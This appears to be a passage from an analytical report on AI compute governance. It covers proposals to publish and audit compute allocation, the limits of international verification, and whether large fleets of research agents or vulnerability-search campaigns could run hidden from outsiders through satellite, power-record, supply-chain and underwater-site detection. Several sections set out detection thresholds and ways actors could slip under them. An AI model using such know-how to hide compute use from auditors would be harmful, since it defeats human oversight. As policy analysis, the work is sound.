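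Employees are more likely than customers or investors to notice a diversion, because some of them would lose chips. Hindustan Times, for example, reported on Noam Shazeer's dispute with Google over one team's allocation. But if a campaign needed only a few dozen chips, colleagues would not miss them, and only a few people would have to know about it.

### Publishing compute by purpose

Outsiders rely mainly on a developer's own account of how it divides its computing power. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe the public evidence on automated AI research as patchy and voluntarily disclosed (*When AI Builds AI*, 2026). They warn that such research could speed up enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it.

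Anthropic has started to publish some figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three measures the company wants the public to follow. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. According to Soni, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The company counted a project as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

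In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a more complete system. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that companies should regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how this could work.

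Under their proposal, a developer would log each job's GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. Inference records would also include the model, the number of tokens and a transcript, unless the customer's contract prevents the developer from keeping a transcript. Research records would include the code, the data and links to any agents or other jobs that the job started. The developer would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of projects that it claims do not improve AI capabilities. An independent auditor would then check the results.

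Dean and Larsen classify inference as external or internal by who uses the output. External inference serves customers through an app, a website or a paid API. Internal inference includes the company's coding agents, its evaluations and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Records of whose request it was can distinguish the two even when the chips behave in the same way and a power meter cannot. The records would also mark customer requests whose text later feeds into training, and the published total for capability research would include them.

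*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes slowing AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. The table shows the worked examples from Larsen and Dean's blog version (2026). The percentages are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
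| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have powerful reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even with those incentives. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has yet built and tested.

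An error of that size could be acceptable in an agreement that reduced capability research from two thirds of a company's compute to a fifth, but it would be large enough to hide every campaign described so far. If the 6 per cent refers to total compute, it would be about 71,000 H100-equivalents in Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, almost as many as the highest estimate for running 30,000 agents without experiments. It would also be about $600 million a quarter, enough to pay for 30,000 searches like the one of OpenBSD.

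The categories would not reveal most campaigns either. If an intelligence agency paid for a search for vulnerabilities, it would fall under service to customers. If the developer ran the search itself, it could fall under research that doesn't improve AI capabilities. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for sorting such work and treats activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for controlling the pace of AI development, where small projects matter less. But for a vulnerability search or a weapons-related question, the amount of computing is a poor measure of the result's importance.

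Proposals for international verification have a similar limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses its chips: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It covers only uses that take thousands of chips for several months. The OpenBSD search was far too small to qualify, and the Navier–Stokes work used enough chips but lasted only 88 hours.

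An auditor could still find a small campaign by reading the records of individual jobs instead of the published totals. The auditor would need transcripts, enough staff or trustworthy software to examine them, and permission to look for something other than AI research. The records would not cover uses on open models or closed government networks.

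## Which uses would require visible new capacity?

A use of AI forces its owner to build when its peak demand exceeds the computing power the owner can divert from its own fleet or rent from someone else:

new capacity needed = peak demand − diverted capacity − rented capacity

A campaign can usually avoid new construction by running more slowly. The Navier–Stokes work drew an estimated 27 megawatts for 88 hours, so an owner with 20 megawatts could have done it in five days. An owner who wants a standing workforce of agents can't slow it down in this way, so a million research agents would be the hardest use to run without new construction. They would need about 440 megawatts on Blackwell chips, or 1,750 with a model that takes four times as much chip time per token.

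### A million agents for three actors

The table covers three hypothetical actors, all using Blackwell chips. A developer has 1.9 gigawatts, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, and can divert the half that doesn't serve customers. A state can divert 200 megawatts from companies it controls, and a smaller actor has only 20 megawatts. The two ends of each range come from the central estimate and the heavier model, in either order.

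| Power the actor can use | Agents it could run | Extra power needed for a million |
|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | 540,000 to 2.2 million | None, or 800 MW with the heavier model |
| 200 MW | 114,000 to 455,000 | 240 to 1,550 MW |
| 20 MW | 11,000 to 45,000 | 420 to 1,730 MW |

On the central estimate, the developer could run a million agents without building new capacity. OpenAI's older chips would make this harder than the table suggests, because the agents would take a third of the whole fleet. With the heavier model, the developer would have to build more capacity or wait. If analysts are right that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, half of that would be enough for either model.

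The compute used for experiments could change this result. If experiments used as much compute as the agents' own inference, the total would be 880 megawatts, still just within the developer's capacity. If the agents' inference were only 9 per cent of the total, as in the Athanor campaign, the total would be 4,900 megawatts, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity in 2025.

The state would have to find at least 240 more megawatts, and probably many more if its chips were less efficient than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is close to this actor in size. It has 170 megawatts of IT power (for the computing equipment, not the cooling) and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the central estimate of 0.6 H100-equivalents per agent, it could run 135,000 agents. Blackwell racks using the same power would run about 386,000.

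The smallest actor would need at least 22 times its present capacity. But 20 megawatts is enough to run 30,000 agents, by the central estimate, or to search 10,000 codebases over a year.

Renting could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic leased more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX in 2026, which is more than the state's smallest shortfall. IREN earns $22 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, 240 megawatts would cost $5.3 billion a year and 420 megawatts would cost $9.2 billion. A rental of that size would require no construction, but the cloud company, its lenders and probably its investors would know about it. Building the capacity instead would cost a few years' rent at most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical capital cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or about $7 billion for 240 megawatts and $13 billion for 420.

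### What outsiders can see at each size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They were concerned with enforcing international limits on AI, which involves three tasks: keeping known sites to the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They found that eight published proposals paid most attention to known sites, but they think finding hidden chips is the task that fails as the sites of concern get smaller.

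Their estimates assume about 1 kilowatt per H100. At the 1.3 kilowatts used for earlier estimates, the power figures would be about a third higher.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider would see | Research agents it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A unit the size of a shipping container, with ordinary air conditioning | 40 to 170 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 400 to 1,700 |
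| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for the building's size | 4,000 to 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with its own substation and extensive cooling | 42,000 to 167,000 |

Seen from above, the main sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators generally use air-cooled chillers, which are common on many kinds of building.

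Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner wasn't trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. That boundary rests on one test of a program that researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and an intelligence agency might do better than an open-source program.

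Satellite images may also be less reliable for large sites than this test suggests. Scher and Thiergart think analysts using them are unlikely to be able to tell an AI data centre from any other data centre, and might mistake one for an industrial building. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

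Electricity records provide a separate check. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt load, but it could also belong to a chemical plant, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Getting the records requires the utility's cooperation, and they cover only electricity from the grid, so they are most useful for checking a site that already looks suspicious.

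The number of candidate sites matters as much as their appearance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An international inspectorate could visit a thousand sites but could hardly visit 30,000, and the larger search would also have to cover millions of ordinary businesses with similar power use.

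### What supply chains can show

Sales records can show that chips are unaccounted for, even when nobody knows where those chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on how many chips the largest hidden site could hold.

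The upper limit on the number of missing chips is too high to rule out a million hidden agents, which would need only 600,000 H100-equivalents on the central estimate. But the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1,300 megawatts, more than any data centre Epoch AI had found in operation by November 2026.

Records are more useful for tracking chips that haven't been made yet. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a known building, and this would work about as well for small sites as for large ones. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those parts could also help governments find an undeclared site.

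All these methods work less well when a site's owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site at the top of that range would be far too small for a million agents. It could run the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working in August 2026, but not if each also ordered as many experiments as the agents in the Athanor campaign did.

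### Data centres under water

Some analysts have suggested that a state could evade an AI treaty by putting data centres on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could train a leading model this way on 100,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts and the whole installation about 150, which would require at least 75 capsules of 2 megawatts each. The capsule that Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 0.24 megawatts.

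According to Teague and colleagues, power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Their study doesn't cover inference, for which repairs might be less urgent because a failed server stops only the agents using it, while in training it can halt the whole run.

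Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a running seabed site, and microphones would have to be fairly close to pick up its sound. Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Few yards can build large pressure-proof hulls, and those yards are well known. Teague and colleagues conclude that a seabed site is possible but much less likely than a hidden one on land.

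### How much warning construction gives

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Observers can follow much of that process. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing of land or from local permits. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, so an observer who knew where to look would normally have at least five months' notice before the building started operating.

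SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 shows how fast a determined company can build. In Epoch AI's dataset, the site went from no computing power in early September 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents in mid-October and 560,000 by April 2026. The last figure is almost enough for a million agents on the central estimate. Diverting existing chips is much faster. OpenAI took more than half the GPUs away from Astra-class models in a week, and the change wasn't visible from outside.

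What counts as a conspicuous site is changing quickly. Since mid-2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months, and the record for electrical power about every ten months. In March 2026, the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, became the first site tracked by Epoch AI to pass 600,000 H100-equivalents, reaching 690,000.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts in November, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. On the central estimate, a million agents would use a little over two fifths of New Carlisle's capacity. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts by 2028, which would be enough to run them even with the heavier model. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

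A new 440-megawatt site would still be hard to miss. Epoch AI compares a gigawatt to the electricity use of around a million US homes, so the site would use as much as around 440,000 homes, or a medium-sized city. But by 2028 it would be less than a fifth the size of the largest commercial site.

### A visible site is not an explained one

Many ordinary commercial data centres are missing from public lists. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the missing sites are probably smaller or less well documented than the listed ones, so a site's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that its owner is hiding something.

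Even a well-documented site may have an unknown purpose. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a Google site in Nebraska as having 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, but marks Google DeepMind's use of it as speculative. Epoch AI's dataset lists no chip owner or user for a site called DayOne Nusajaya, which it estimates had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Developers often keep their rental deals secret. The user can also change while the building stays the same. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but the dataset lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI also notes that companies may use one data centre to experiment on models, train them and serve customers.

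A few features of a site could still suggest a strategic purpose. The clearest is ownership by a defence ministry or intelligence agency, but a government could avoid this sign by working through a commercial company, whose own employees may not know what a government customer is doing. A location on a military base would also raise suspicion, but a remote location would not, since companies build where land and electricity are cheap. For example, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about a gigawatt in Ulanqab, an inland city far from most of the Chinese company's users. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

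Secrecy and heavy security are also common at commercial sites. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says that developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, and gives Meta's Wildcat LLC as an example. Cleanview sells a tracker of such projects, so it has an interest in stressing how hard they are to find, but the example is specific. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt of IT power, a 440-megawatt site would hold about $11 billion of hardware, so guards and fences reveal little about what the site is used for.

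A lack of customers would be more informative. At IREN's rates, 440 megawatts could earn almost $10 billion a year, and an owner without customers would be giving up that income. But an AI developer's research site may have no customers either. Most of Anthropic's computing budget, for example, goes on training, research and internal use. A lack of customers is therefore suspicious mainly when the owner has no AI business that would explain so much research.

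None of these signs would prove much alone. Suppose one large site in a hundred is strategic, and one of the signs is ten times as common at strategic sites as at others. A site with that sign would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being strategic. That might justify an inspection or a closer look at the owner's finances, but not an accusation.

### Does inference make large sites unnecessary?

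Watching for large data centres could miss much of what matters if inference doesn't need them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that inference will increasingly be possible without them, at least for models in public use. If developers improve their models mainly by having them reason for longer when people use them, Ord expects less need for huge sites and for a large power supply in one location, because inference is easier to spread out than training.

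This would weaken several forms of government oversight. Officials could no longer track new leading models just by watching the largest data centres. More companies could supply the computing power, so checks on cloud customers and controls on chip exports would also be less effective. An earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), adds that governments could lose a bargaining tool. A developer may accept conditions in return for faster approval of a power plant beside its data centre, but it may not need that approval if it can spread its chips across several sites.

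Ord makes this claim only about inference after a model's release. Developers can also use inference to produce training data. A model reasons at length, and the developer trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra reasoning, then repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Ord thinks the method could let developers return to larger and larger training runs, which would keep large sites useful. The inference could still run elsewhere, as it can in reinforcement learning.

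So far, developers have concentrated inference as well as training at large sites. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plans to train models on them. The size of the largest site has also kept doubling since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Ord could still be right that large sites will become less necessary, because companies may have other reasons to build them. A large site lets a developer switch the same chips between training and serving users, and power may be easier to obtain in one large block than in many small ones.

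Spreading inference across many sites also doesn't reduce the total power needed. A million agents need 440 megawatts wherever they run, which would take 44 sites of 10 megawatts each. If observers had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. A single supplier or employee could also reveal several sites at once. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a watch list of the very largest data centres, but it is a weaker objection to counting all the sites above 10 megawatts and tracking the chips that go into them.

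### How the line moves

The estimate of 440 megawatts applies to the chips and models of mid-2026. If the power needed for the same work falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach 44 megawatts, a tenth of today's level, after ln 10 ÷ ln *r* years. The table also shows when a million agents would fit within the state's 200 megawatts and the smaller actor's 20 megawatts.

| Yearly fall in the power needed | Until 200 MW is enough | Until 44 MW is enough | Until 20 MW is enough |
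|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43-fold | 2.2 years | 6.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 4-fold | 7 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 16 months |

The slowest rate counts only better hardware. Computing power at the largest sites has grown about 3.3-fold a year and electrical power 2.3-fold, so computing power per watt has grown about 1.43-fold a year. This rate is probably too low for agents, which gain more from better memory than figures for raw computing power reflect. It also leaves out improvements in the models.

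The middle rate comes from Forethought, which says the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year, through better methods and cheaper computing. Inference may not follow the same trend, but if it did, a million agents of mid-2026 quality would need 44 megawatts by early 2028 and 10 megawatts about a year later, which would put them at the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

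The tenfold rate is illustrative, but it is not absurd. The median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost 60 per cent less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, and two or three such improvements in a year would cut the cost roughly tenfold.

Prices are an imperfect guide to electricity use, though. A developer can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, without reducing the power its data centre needs, and a cheaper chip may use as much electricity as the one it replaces. A forecast based on prices alone could therefore predict that a use will become easy to hide sooner than it does.

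Frontier developers are also spending more on computing. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If developers use every efficiency gain to run larger models or let them reason for longer, a million of the newest agents will need as much power as before, or more. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A million such agents would need 44 gigawatts instead of 440 megawatts.

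Whether a use will still need visible construction in a few years therefore depends on how good its model has to be. An attacker looking for flaws in old software might be satisfied with a model from 2026, and would need less power each year to run it. A state that wanted its AI research to keep pace with the leading developers would need their newest methods and similar amounts of computing power, and would have to keep building as they did.
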